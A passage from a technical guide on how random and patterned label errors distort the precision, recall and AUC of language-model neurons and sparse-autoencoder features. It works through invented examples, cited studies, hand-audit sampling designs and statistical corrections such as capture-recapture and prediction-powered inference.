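Label errors can also enter a study when a researcher trains a probe. A one-neuron probe usually predicts that the property is present when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5. With the invented rule, a token on which the neuron fires has a 54 per cent chance of carrying the label, so the probe narrowly predicts "yes". If the rule missed 50 per cent of the true cases, that chance would be 45 per cent. The probe would then predict "no" for every token, and its recall would drop from 0.90 to zero.

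The neuron still carries the information, but the cutoff is in the wrong place. If a token has a true probability of 0.5 of having the property, its probability of carrying the label is (1 − m + a)/2. The cutoff should therefore be this value, which is 0.30 for the invented rule and 0.49 for the tagger. Menon and colleagues discuss this adjustment as part of a general result that random label errors change the probabilities but keep examples in the same order, so any cutoff intended for correct labels has an equivalent for labels with errors. Rebalancing also avoids the problem here, because a firing has a 98 per cent chance of being on a labelled token when 20 per cent of the tokens in the sample are labelled.

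Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether wrong labels affect probes built from sparse-autoencoder features less than ordinary probes. They thought this might be so because using a few features that already match human concepts should make a probe less able to fit the errors. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, for tasks such as identifying front-page headlines and basketball players, and used activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B.

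In the label-noise condition, they flipped a random fraction of the training labels, varying the fraction from 0 to 0.5 in 11 steps. They left the test labels unaltered so that a probe couldn't score well by reproducing the added errors. They compared ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations with a probe on 128 features chosen by the difference of class means. In other conditions they used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, but here the validation labels were corrupted too, so they fixed the two methods in advance.

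The feature probes had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression at any noise level, and on average they did slightly worse. Part of the reason is that label noise makes it harder to choose the right features. If the two classes are equally common and the researcher flips a share e of the labels, every difference between class means is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The features keep the same order on average, but at 40 per cent noise the differences are only a fifth as large, while the sampling variation stays about the same. The researcher would need roughly 25 times as many examples to choose features equally reliably, and these datasets had at most 1,024 training examples each.

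The experiment tests only random label flips in both directions. These resemble the errors of careless annotators more than those of a rule that misses 40 per cent of the true cases and produces no false positives. The experiment also measures how well a probe classifies whole prompts from the activations at their last token, so it gives only indirect evidence about the scores of single neurons.

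Kantamneni and colleagues also found what appear to be many wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from an autoencoder with about a million features, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. They read the sentences labeled grammatical on which it fired, and many looked ungrammatical. Some of the feature's apparent false positives were therefore probably correct.

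To check, they asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote as the better label. The vote disagreed with about 25 per cent of CoLA's labels. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13 per cent. The higher figure may partly reflect the models' own mistakes, or a stricter idea of grammar than CoLA's creators intended, so 25 per cent is not a reliable error rate.

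They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the vote. Logistic regression, the 128-feature probe, the single feature and CoLA's original labels all had about the same accuracy. But on the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst. One plausible reason is that a probe with only one feature has much less capacity to learn the dataset's mistakes than a probe with thousands of inputs.

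Logistic regression also flagged sentences that looked ungrammatical despite their labels, so the feature was not necessary to find these errors. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among several cases in which an apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared once they tried a simpler method. For a neuron study, the disagreements themselves are useful. When a detector confidently and repeatedly disagrees with the labels, either it has learned something slightly different from the property or those labels are wrong, and its score alone does not show which.

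## When label errors follow a pattern

The formulas for random error fail when a rule's mistakes are concentrated on particular words, such as "went", and the neuron responds differently to those words. A worse neuron can then score higher than a better one.

Tagging errors cluster too. *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most* (2021) lists the five most common errors for each of its treebanks, and 19 of these 55 errors involve adjectives. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) counts the tags for the phrase "going to work" in the British National Corpus, where "work" can be a noun ("she's going to work by bus") or a verb ("it's going to work"). In the 274 cases that were clear in context, the tags were right for 78 of 88 nouns but only 29 of 186 verbs, an error rate of 84 per cent for the verbs.

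### How a rule can pick the wrong neuron

An invented text of 1,000,000 tokens contains 10,000 past-tense verbs, of which 5,500 end in "-ed" and 4,500 are irregular, like "went". Neuron R fires only on the "-ed" forms, and neuron P fires on all 10,000. A rule labels every word that ends in "-ed" as a past-tense verb, and the text has no other words with that ending, such as "hundred".

| | Neuron R | Neuron P |
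|---|---|---|
| True precision | 1 | 1 |
| True recall | 0.55 | 1 |
| True F1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Precision with the rule | 1 | 0.55 |
| Recall with the rule | 1 | 1 |
| F1 with the rule | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 if 45% of labels were missing at random | 0.55 | 0.71 |

With the rule's labels, the spelling neuron scores higher and the grammar neuron, P, looks impure, because 4,500 of P's firings count as stray. If the same number of labels were missing at random, both scores would fall but P would stay ahead.

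The difference lies in which true cases the rule misses. Let g be the rule's miss rate among the true cases on which the neuron fires, and m its miss rate among all true cases. If the rule produces no false labels, then

apparent precision = true precision × (1 − g)

apparent recall = true recall × (1 − g) / (1 − m)

When errors are random, g equals m and the measured recall is correct. For R, g is 0 and m is 0.45, so a true recall of 0.55 is measured as 1.

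AUC ranks neurons in the right order when label errors are random, but it can rank them wrongly when the errors follow a pattern. R's true AUC is 0.775 and P's is 1. With the rule's labels, R scores 1 and P scores 0.998, which most researchers would read as a tie.

Suppose the text also contains 2,000 words like "hundred", which the rule mislabels, and R fires on those too. R's true F1 drops to 0.63, but its score against the rule is still perfect because R and the rule select exactly the same tokens.

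A researcher who knows about the irregular verbs can score them separately. P fires on all of them and R on none, so even a short word list would distinguish the two neurons. Patterns that nobody has thought of are harder to catch, which is one reason to audit labels by hand.

### What patterned errors cost in practice

The best measurements come from training classifiers, so they apply more directly to probes than to single-neuron scores. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared real label errors with simulated ones. They collected six sets of imperfect labels for 5,885 news sentences, where the task was to find and classify names. For each set, they made a counterpart with random errors that matched how often each class was mistaken for each other class. They then trained the same model on each version and tested it on corrected labels, where a model trained on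 clean labels scores 94.0.

| Source of the labels | F1 after real errors | F1 after simulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, best available answer | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against databases of names | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Vote among rules and other weak sources | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Average | 74.4 | 76.9 |

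About 5 or 6 per cent of the expert labels were wrong. With these labels, real errors lowered the model's score by four points, while simulated errors barely changed it. The simulated sets had slightly more errors than the real ones, so the number of errors doesn't explain the gap.

The vote among rules showed the opposite result. It pooled 16 sources, which may have broken up the error pattern of any single one. The labelling methods also made different kinds of errors. Missed names made up 65 per cent of the errors from database matching but only 17 per cent of those from the vote, while 45 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors were words wrongly labelled as names.

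Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found a larger contrast in classifying news by topic. When they replaced 70 per cent of the labels in an English dataset with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10 per cent. The labels in a Hausa dataset came from word lists, such as a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". About half of those labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35 per cent.

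The Hausa dataset had about 2,000 training examples and the English one had 108,000, so size may explain some of this. How well the model's predictions fitted the labels is stronger evidence. With random errors, the predictions fitted the wrong labels much worse than the right ones, and this difference alone identified wrong labels with an AUC above 0.9. With word-list errors, the separation was clearly weaker. A model can learn a word list's mistakes because they are regular, and a probe trained on rule labels can presumably do the same.

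### When the tagger and the model make the same mistake

Tagger labels can cause the opposite problem, making a neuron look more accurate than it is. A tagger and a language model both learn from text which cues signal the past tense, and both may make errors on verbs like "put" and "set", whose past and present forms are identical. If a neuron fails to activate on the same past-tense verbs that the tagger misses, the study counts those failures as correct.

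Suppose a text has 10,000 past-tense verbs. A neuron fires on 9,000 of them and on nothing else. A tagger misses 600 of the 10,000 and adds no false labels.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tagger misses 600 at random | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Tagger misses 600 on which the neuron is silent | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the apparent score is higher than the true one. A high score is good evidence for a neuron when the label errors are random, but weaker evidence when the errors are shared.

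The counts for "going to work" illustrate how large this effect could be. If a noun neuron fired on "work" in all 274 cases, its true precision on the phrase would be 0.32, since only 88 of the cases are nouns. If the tagger had marked the 157 mistagged verbs as nouns, the neuron's apparent precision would be 0.86.

No one seems to have measured how often taggers and language-model neurons fail on the same words. The closest evidence is about mistakes that taggers share with treebanks. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* reports that mistagged words in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus affect both the training and test sets, so some of a tagger's wrong answers count as correct.

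A researcher could easily measure how often the tagger and the neuron miss the same past-tense verbs by using text with gold labels and comparing the neuron's recall on the verbs the tagger misses with its recall on the rest. The overlap is probably larger when the tagger is itself built on a pretrained language model.

### Choosing the best of many neurons

Studies usually test multiple neurons or multiple labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They labeled each feature with the candidate property that had the highest F1. The candidates included single names, names in a particular position, and groups of up to 10 names, or 30 for features trained on web text.

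The labels in that study came straight from the names and word order of the sentences, so label error was not the problem. But Makelov and colleagues point out that, by F1 alone, the best interpretation of any feature is the set of inputs on which it fires, so a useful interpretation also has to be simple. Similarly, when a researcher searches for a neuron that fits a set of labels, the perfect match is one that reproduces the labels, mistakes included. The more neurons the researcher tries, the closer the best one is likely to come to that.

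As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the neurons' true F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, and their fit to the labels' mistakes adds or subtracts an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. The apparent scores then have a standard deviation of 0.05. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 neurons scores about 0.08 above average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.16. In both cases, 36 per cent of the lead (0.03² / 0.05²) comes from the labels' mistakes, which is about 0.03 with 10 neurons and 0.06 with 1,000.

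Testing the winning neuron on new text removes any advantage it gained by luck in the first sample, but not an advantage that comes from patterned label errors. The rule makes the same mistakes in the new text, so neuron R scores perfectly on both samples. Removing this advantage requires testing the winner against labels from a different source, preferably gold labels.

Antverg and Belinkov found that one of their two probes, which assumes normally distributed activations, tended to memorise which label went with which word. A rule's mistakes also occur on particular words, so such a probe could learn them and then score well on test labels that contain the same mistakes.

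### Missed label or silent neuron

Each combination of label and firing can mean two things, depending on whether the token truly has the property.

| Label | Neuron | If the token has the property | If it lacks the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | fires | correct | shared error, counted as a hit |
| yes | silent | silent neuron | false label |
| no | fires | missed label | stray firing |
| no | silent | shared error, counted as correct | correct |

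The two middle rows are the disagreements, and reading the tokens in context usually settles them. The last row is harder because a word that both the label and the neuron miss, such as "went", won't appear in any list of disagreements. The researcher again needs an outside source, this time one independent of both the rule and the neuron.

Once it's clear that the property is present and the neuron doesn't activate, there are two possible explanations. The model may have failed to detect the property on that token, or it may represent it elsewhere. A probe on the whole layer can distinguish these, since it should find the property only in the second case. The researcher can then switch off other neurons or features one at a time to see which of them matters.

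### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this combination in *A is for Absorption* to show that apparently clear features have hidden gaps. They studied the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The labels are exact because "short", for example, begins with S by definition.

Their prompts gave a few solved examples and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word's token. Then, in each sparse autoencoder from a public collection, they picked the feature for each letter whose direction was closest to that of the letter's probe. No autoencoder's features matched the probes' F1 scores. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few features active at a time, and low precision and high recall in those with many.

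In one autoencoder for layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short" (with its leading space), although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", activated instead.

Feature 1085 was only about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as feature 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. When they removed the part of feature 1085 along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So for this word, the feature for "short" supplied the first-letter information that the feature for S normally supplies, which they call absorption.

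The cause is the training penalty that keeps most features at zero. Every "short" begins with S, so the autoencoder can build the S direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off. In a toy model, a general property occurs in 25 per cent of inputs, and a specific one occurs in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. With d for the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the penalty on the two features is proportional to

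0.05 × (2 − d) + 0.20

This value falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, while reconstruction stays perfect. Training therefore pushes towards absorption. When the toy properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each of them correctly.

When the strength of the general property varied, absorption was only partial, and the general feature fired at 0.22 in a case where it would otherwise have fired at about 1. Whether the feature counts as inactive at 0.22 depends on the researcher's threshold.

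To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first excluded harmless splitting, such as separate features for capital and lowercase L. They grouped such features, adding one to the group if it raised the F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly while every feature in the group was inactive, and estimated the effect of switching off each active feature on those tokens. They counted a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect than the second. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

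"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested on a language model, including some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the main feature together or where the main feature still fires weakly.

Exact labels made these gaps visible, because when the feature did not activate on a word labelled "starts with S", the label could not be wrong. We can infer fairly safely that noisy labels would have hidden the gaps. Suppose 1,000 tokens carry the label "starts with S", 50 of the labels are false, and the feature does not activate on those 50 or on 30 absorbed words. Only 30 of these 80 cases are real gaps, but a researcher who knew that 5 per cent of the labels were wrong might dismiss all 80 as label errors.

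A rule whose errors follow a pattern could completely hide the gaps in a feature's activation. If a feature for "went" absorbed the past tense, the general past-tense feature would not activate on "went". The "-ed" rule doesn't label "went" as past tense, so the missing activation would be scored as correct.

If R were a sparse-autoencoder feature, absorption could also explain why it doesn't activate on irregular verbs. R might represent the past tense in general, with features for individual verbs having absorbed the irregular cases. R's scores would be the same under either explanation, so researchers would have to switch off the other features to tell which was right. Something similar may explain the gaps in the Arabic feature, which other features filled. Absorption is less likely in ordinary neurons because they aren't trained with the sparsity penalty.

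### Descriptions that misstate a feature's range

A feature can also have gaps that its written description does not mention. Papers often call these descriptions labels too, but they apply to features, not tokens.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested descriptions that language models had written for features of Gemma 3 27B. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert Serbian from either alphabet to the other without loss. Karne kept the features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, but left out those whose descriptions concerned spelling or a particular language. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the remaining features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

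| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably overstated, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between Serbian's two alphabets doesn't have this problem. At layer 53, the features missed Serbian words in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. One feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the features work best on the most common forms in the training data, which fits the results but remains untested.

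These miss rates depend on the assumption that the described concept is present in the sentence. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The description fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92 per cent of cases, but the concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences, partly present in 10, and absent from 25. Where the concept was absent, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the description left out.

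A miss can mean that the feature has a gap, or that the description was wrong about what activates it. This ambiguity doesn't affect the difference between the alphabets, because a concept absent from a sentence in one alphabet is also absent in the other. Karne also recorded only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only on earlier tokens would count as a miss.

### Do string rules favour early layers?

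Patterned label errors might also distort claims about where a model represents grammar. Early layers are closest to the token's identity, so neurons like R may be more common there than neurons like P, which have to group words that look nothing alike. If R were in layer 2 and P in layer 10, a researcher using the "-ed" rule would place the past tense in layer 2, and one using correct labels would place it in layer 10. This is an inference that no study seems to have tested directly.

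The indirect evidence is mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17, because by then the model had moved information about the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt. This fits the idea that a token's spelling matters less at its own position in later layers, at least when the prompt asks for a letter. But they found no clear trend in absorption across the layers they could measure.

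Karne's data suggest that surface form can matter in late layers as well. At layer 53 of 62, 45 per cent of the descriptions written by Claude Sonnet made no claim about content, compared with 26 to 30 per cent at the three earlier layers. Most of the descriptions excluded across the four layers were about surface form. The share did not rise in this way for descriptions by a second model, Gemini Flash Lite. A string rule might therefore favour the last layers as well as the first.

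A direct test would score the same neurons twice, with rule labels and with gold labels, and compare the best layer under each. Antverg and Belinkov have already done the gold-label half, using treebank labels to rank neurons in layers 2, 7 and 12 of two multilingual models. Repeating the English tense task with labels from an "-ed" rule would show whether the best layer changes.

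## Checking the labels by hand and correcting the scores

Someone has to read tokens in context to tell missed labels from stray firings. Reading about a hundred is often enough to correct a neuron's precision, if the researcher samples them from the right set of tokens, but correcting its recall takes much more work.

### Four groups of tokens

The researcher first sorts the tokens into four groups, according to whether the neuron fires on each token and whether the rule labels it. In the invented text of 1,000,000 tokens, the neuron fires on 10,000 tokens and the rule labels 6,000. The researcher can count the tokens in each group but does not know the numbers in the last column.

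| Group | Tokens | Tokens with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled firings | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Unlabelled firings | 4,600 | 3,600 |
| Silent labelled tokens | 600 | 600 |
| Silent unlabelled tokens | 989,400 | 400 |

The unlabelled firings are worth reading first because they include every missed label that lowers the neuron's precision, yet make up less than half a per cent of the text. They also include the neuron's real stray firings, which show what else it responds to.

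The labelled tokens on which the neuron fires need a smaller check, because a false label among them counts as a hit and raises precision. The labelled tokens on which it doesn't fire affect recall. With the invented tagger there are 1,959 of these, and 989 have false labels, so about half of the neuron's apparent misses are tagger errors. Checking a sample of 100 would make this clear.

Some researchers correct the labels before they score any neurons. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied how often neurons in an image classifier fire on images that lack their concept. They found the object labels in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, too incomplete for this, because when a neuron for buildings fired on an unlabelled building, the firing would be wrongly counted as an error. So they had crowd workers add missing labels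 to 1,050 randomly chosen images. Because the images were chosen at random, the new labels help with images where a neuron stays silent as well as those where it fires, but most of the effort goes into images where a given neuron doesn't fire.

### How to do the reading

The annotation rule should be written down before anyone starts reading the examples. For past-tense verbs, it has to cover whether "had bought", "a painted door" and the "'d" in "I'd" count, and which piece of a split verb counts. A researcher who decides that participles are past-tense verbs only after noticing that the neuron fires on them has fitted the property to the neuron. If an unforeseen case forces a change to the rule, the annotators should apply the new version to everything they have already read.

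Next, the researcher draws tokens at random from each group and records each group's size. Taking only the strongest firings would measure the neuron's precision at high activations, but a neuron can be much less precise at low ones. If the researcher picked the neuron because of its score, the tokens should also come from text that wasn't used to choose it.

The annotators should see neither the activation nor the label. Hiding these values isn't enough if a batch contains only unlabelled firings, because anyone who knows the study design can infer both. Mixing in tokens from the other groups prevents this. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study that used a language model to judge recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form showed annotators the model's verdict and that this pulls them towards it.

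Annotators need the whole sentence. In "They put it away yesterday", the last word shows that "put" is in the past tense, but a model that reads from left to right has only the earlier words when it processes "put". The token is still in the past tense. Flagging such cases is useful because, when a neuron doesn't activate on them, the earlier words may not have given the model enough information to identify the tense.

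Two people should annotate the same tokens independently. Suppose both say yes to 74 of the 100 unlabelled firings, both say no to 16, and they disagree on 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 90 per cent. But each says yes to 79 tokens, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 67 per cent. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.70. The annotators then discuss the 10 disagreements, or a third person decides them. If four of these turn out to be past-tense verbs, the total is 78 out of 100.

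Reporting the four counts is better than reporting kappa alone, because kappa can be low when nearly every token gets the same answer, even if the annotators rarely disagree.

### Corrected precision

Let L be the share of firings that carry the label, c the share of labelled firings that have the property, and u the share of unlabelled firings that have it. Then

corrected precision = L·c + (1 − L)·u

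Here L is 0.54, c is 1 because this rule makes no false labels, and u is 0.78 in the sample. The corrected precision is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.78 = 0.90, which is the neuron's true precision.

Only the second term is uncertain. Its 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.46 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 0.04, so precision lies between roughly 0.86 and 0.94. Drawing 100 tokens from all 10,000 firings without using the labels would have given a margin of about 0.06, and reducing that to 0.04 would have taken about 250 tokens. Although the rule misses 40 per cent of the true cases, using its labels therefore cuts the number of tokens to read by more than half.

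In a real study c is unknown too. If 100 labelled firings all prove correct, up to about 3 per cent of that group could still be false labels, which would lower precision by at most 0.016. If some prove false, their share goes into the formula as c, and the margin gains a second term:

margin = 1.96 × √[L²·c(1 − c)/n₁ + (1 − L)²·u(1 − u)/n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled firings that the annotators read.

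The interval covers only sampling error. The correction works even if the label errors aren't random, because the hand-checked sample measures them directly among the firings. For example, it would restore the full precision of Neuron P, which fires on irregular verbs that an "-ed" rule misses.

### Why recall is harder

To calculate the neuron's recall, the researcher needs the number of true cases on which it does not fire. The hand-checking so far gives about 8,990 true cases on which it fires (5,400 plus 78 per cent of 4,600) and 600 labelled tokens on which it does not. The remaining 400 true cases are among the 989,400 unlabelled tokens on which it does not fire, or about one in 2,500.

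A random sample of 100 of those tokens has a 96 per cent chance of containing no true cases. If the annotators find none, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 29,000 true cases, so recall could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.94. The annotators would have to read nearly 25,000 tokens to expect ten true cases.

The apparent recall of 0.90 is correct, but only because this rule's errors are random, and researchers usually can't be sure that a rule's errors are random.

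### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Two label sources can play the part of the two catches. In the invented text, the rule finds 6,000 true cases and the tagger 9,700, with 5,820 in common. The tagger has found 97 per cent of the rule's cases, so if it finds the same share of all cases, the total is

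6,000 × 9,700 / 5,820 = 10,000

Together the two sources found 9,880 different cases, so the method has estimated the 120 that both missed without anyone seeing them.

The counts must include only correct labels. The tagger also produced 990 false labels, and including them would raise the estimate to about 11,000. The researcher can check a sample of the tagger's labels to estimate how many are false, then subtract that number from the tagger's count.

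An assumption that is harder to meet is that the two sources miss cases independently. Suppose the rule is "ends in -ed", which finds all 5,500 regular past-tense verbs and none of the 4,500 irregular ones. The tagger finds 99 per cent of the regular verbs but only 94 per cent of the irregular ones, because it misses some forms like "put" and "set".

| | Count |
|---|---|
| True cases the rule finds | 5,500 |
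| True cases the tagger finds | 9,675 |
| In common | 5,445 |
| Estimated total | 9,773 |
| True total | 10,000 |

The estimated total is only 2 per cent too low, but both sources missed the same 270 verbs, and the method estimates that number at 43. Shared misses like these always lower the estimate, and they are likely whenever some cases are hard for both sources. Sources that tend to miss different cases raise it. Estimating regular and irregular verbs separately would normally help, but here the rule finds no irregular verbs, so there is no overlap between the sources from which to estimate how many there are.

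The apparent recall is a capture-recapture estimate with the neuron as the second source. Multiplying the neuron's 9,000 true firings by the rule's 6,000 finds and dividing by the 5,400 in common also gives a total of 10,000. A researcher who trusts recall measured against rule labels is already assuming that the rule and the neuron are independent. With a tagger as the second source, the assumption at least no longer involves the neuron being studied.

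### Sampling where the sources disagree

Annotators can also use a second source of labels to choose which tokens to read. The tagger labels 1,377 of the 989,400 silent unlabelled tokens, and 388 of these 1,377, more than one in four, have the property. If the annotators read 200 of them and find 56 true cases, they can estimate that the group contains about 390, with an interval of roughly 300 to 470. The estimated recall is then 0.90, and the uncertainty in this group changes it by only about 0.01.

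The other 988,023 tokens, which neither source labels, contain just 12 true cases, but the researcher doesn't know that. If the annotators read 1,000 of them and find no true cases, 0.3 per cent of the whole group, or nearly 3,000 tokens, could still be true cases, and recall could be as low as 0.70. Most of the uncertainty now comes from these tokens, even though they almost certainly have little effect on recall.

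Outside knowledge can shrink this remainder. Few tokens could be past-tense verbs, and a list of every word form that can ever be one might cover 50,000 of the 988,023. If the annotators read 1,000 of those 50,000 and find no past-tense verbs, at most about 150 true cases are left, and recall is at least 0.89. This assumes that no token outside the list is a past-tense verb, which fails for misspellings and newly coined verbs.

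Each sampled token has to be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in a rebalanced sample. Every token in the target text also needs some chance of selection, because the sample can't represent tokens that could never be selected.

### Correcting with known error rates

If a researcher knows how often the labels are wrong, a formula can undo the errors without any new reading of the neuron's firings. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Most recent papers on it concern language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by rearranging the same equation that gave apparent precision earlier. With m again the label miss rate and a the label false-alarm rate,

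true share = (labelled share − a) / (1 − m − a)

For the neuron's firings, the "share" that the formula gives is the neuron's precision. This is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 with the rule's labels and (0.873 − 0.001)/0.969 = 0.90 with the tagger's labels. For the whole text, the formula gives the number of true cases, which is the denominator of recall.

One of the two uses is less safe than the other. Suppose the tagger's true false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, and the researcher estimates it from 500 hand-checked tokens that lack the property. The tagger will probably mislabel none or one of them.

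| False labels among 500 tokens | Estimated precision | Estimated number of true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6,900 |

False alarms in the labels barely change precision, because most firings have the property, but they greatly change the estimated number of true cases, because 99 per cent of the text lacks it.

Published uses of the correction have the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three hand-labelled items of one class for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier correctly recognised 91 of 94 negative pairs of review comments, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent. The study sets a corrected share to zero if the uncorrected share is below that rate. Under the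 same rule and false-alarm rate, a text property found in 1 per cent of tokens would have a corrected share of zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator, 1 − m − a, is small, the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. The study of AI reviewers does this by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the result many times, here while resampling whole papers and the classifier's measured error rates. A neuron study could resample whole documents in the same way, so that a mistake repeated within one document isn't counted as many independent mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the hand-checked items between positives and negatives to make the interval narrower.

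Differences between corrected scores are even less reliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an experiment separately, and the difference between them fell from 0.113 to 0.032. With all the uncertainty included, the interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to 0.197, so it was unclear which condition scored higher. The same could easily happen when comparing two neurons whose precisions were corrected separately.

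The formula also assumes that the label errors are random. Neuron R, which fires only on verbs ending in "-ed", has an apparent precision of 1 under the "-ed" rule. Because that rule misses 45 per cent of past-tense verbs, the formula gives R a precision of 1/0.55, or 1.82. Precision cannot exceed 1, so this result is a clear sign that the errors follow a pattern. A neuron that fell partway between R and P could get a wrong but plausible precision.

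### A small gold sample with a large labelled set

Two newer methods drop the assumption about error rates. They use gold labels on a random sample to measure how far off the automatic labels are, then correct the score computed from all the automatic labels.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version, for an average:

corrected average = average of all cheap labels − average of (cheap label − gold label) in the sample

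A neuron's precision is the share of its firings that have the property. Suppose the rule assigns the property to 54 per cent of all 10,000 firings. In a random sample of 200, it also assigns the property to 54 per cent, but hand checking finds it in 90 per cent. The correction is the difference, 0.36, and adding it to 0.54 gives an estimated precision of 0.90. This estimate is right on average however biased the automatic labels are, and whether or not their errors follow a pattern.

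Good cheap labels make the interval narrower, but bad ones can make it wider than if the researcher had ignored them. The 200 firings give these margins:

| Labels used | 95% margin on precision |
|---|---|
| Gold sample alone | 0.042 |
| Gold sample and tagger | 0.023 |
| Gold sample and rule | 0.067 |
| Gold sample and rule, with the rule's weight tuned | 0.039 |

The rule misses so many true cases that subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the rule's labels by a weight, here about 0.22. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight it is never worse than an estimate from the gold labels alone.

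In practice the researcher has to estimate that weight from the same few gold labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ then helps only if the correlation between cheap and gold labels is high enough for the sample size. For normally distributed data it must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of gold labels. Among the neuron's firings, the rule's labels have a correlation of 0.36 with the truth. This is well above the threshold of 0.07 for 200 gold labels but barely above the threshold of 0.35 for ten, so the rule would help very little with a very small sample. These thresholds are only a guide, because yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for calculating in advance how many gold labels a study needs.

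The four-group audit estimates precision under this particular rule better than any of the above. It reached a margin of 0.037 with 100 tokens because it didn't require reading labelled firings that were known to be correct.

Design-based supervised learning is more flexible. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who label documents by machine and then run regressions on the labels. In one of their simulations, labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

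Their method gives every item a substitute label:

substitute label = g + (R/π) × (gold label − g)

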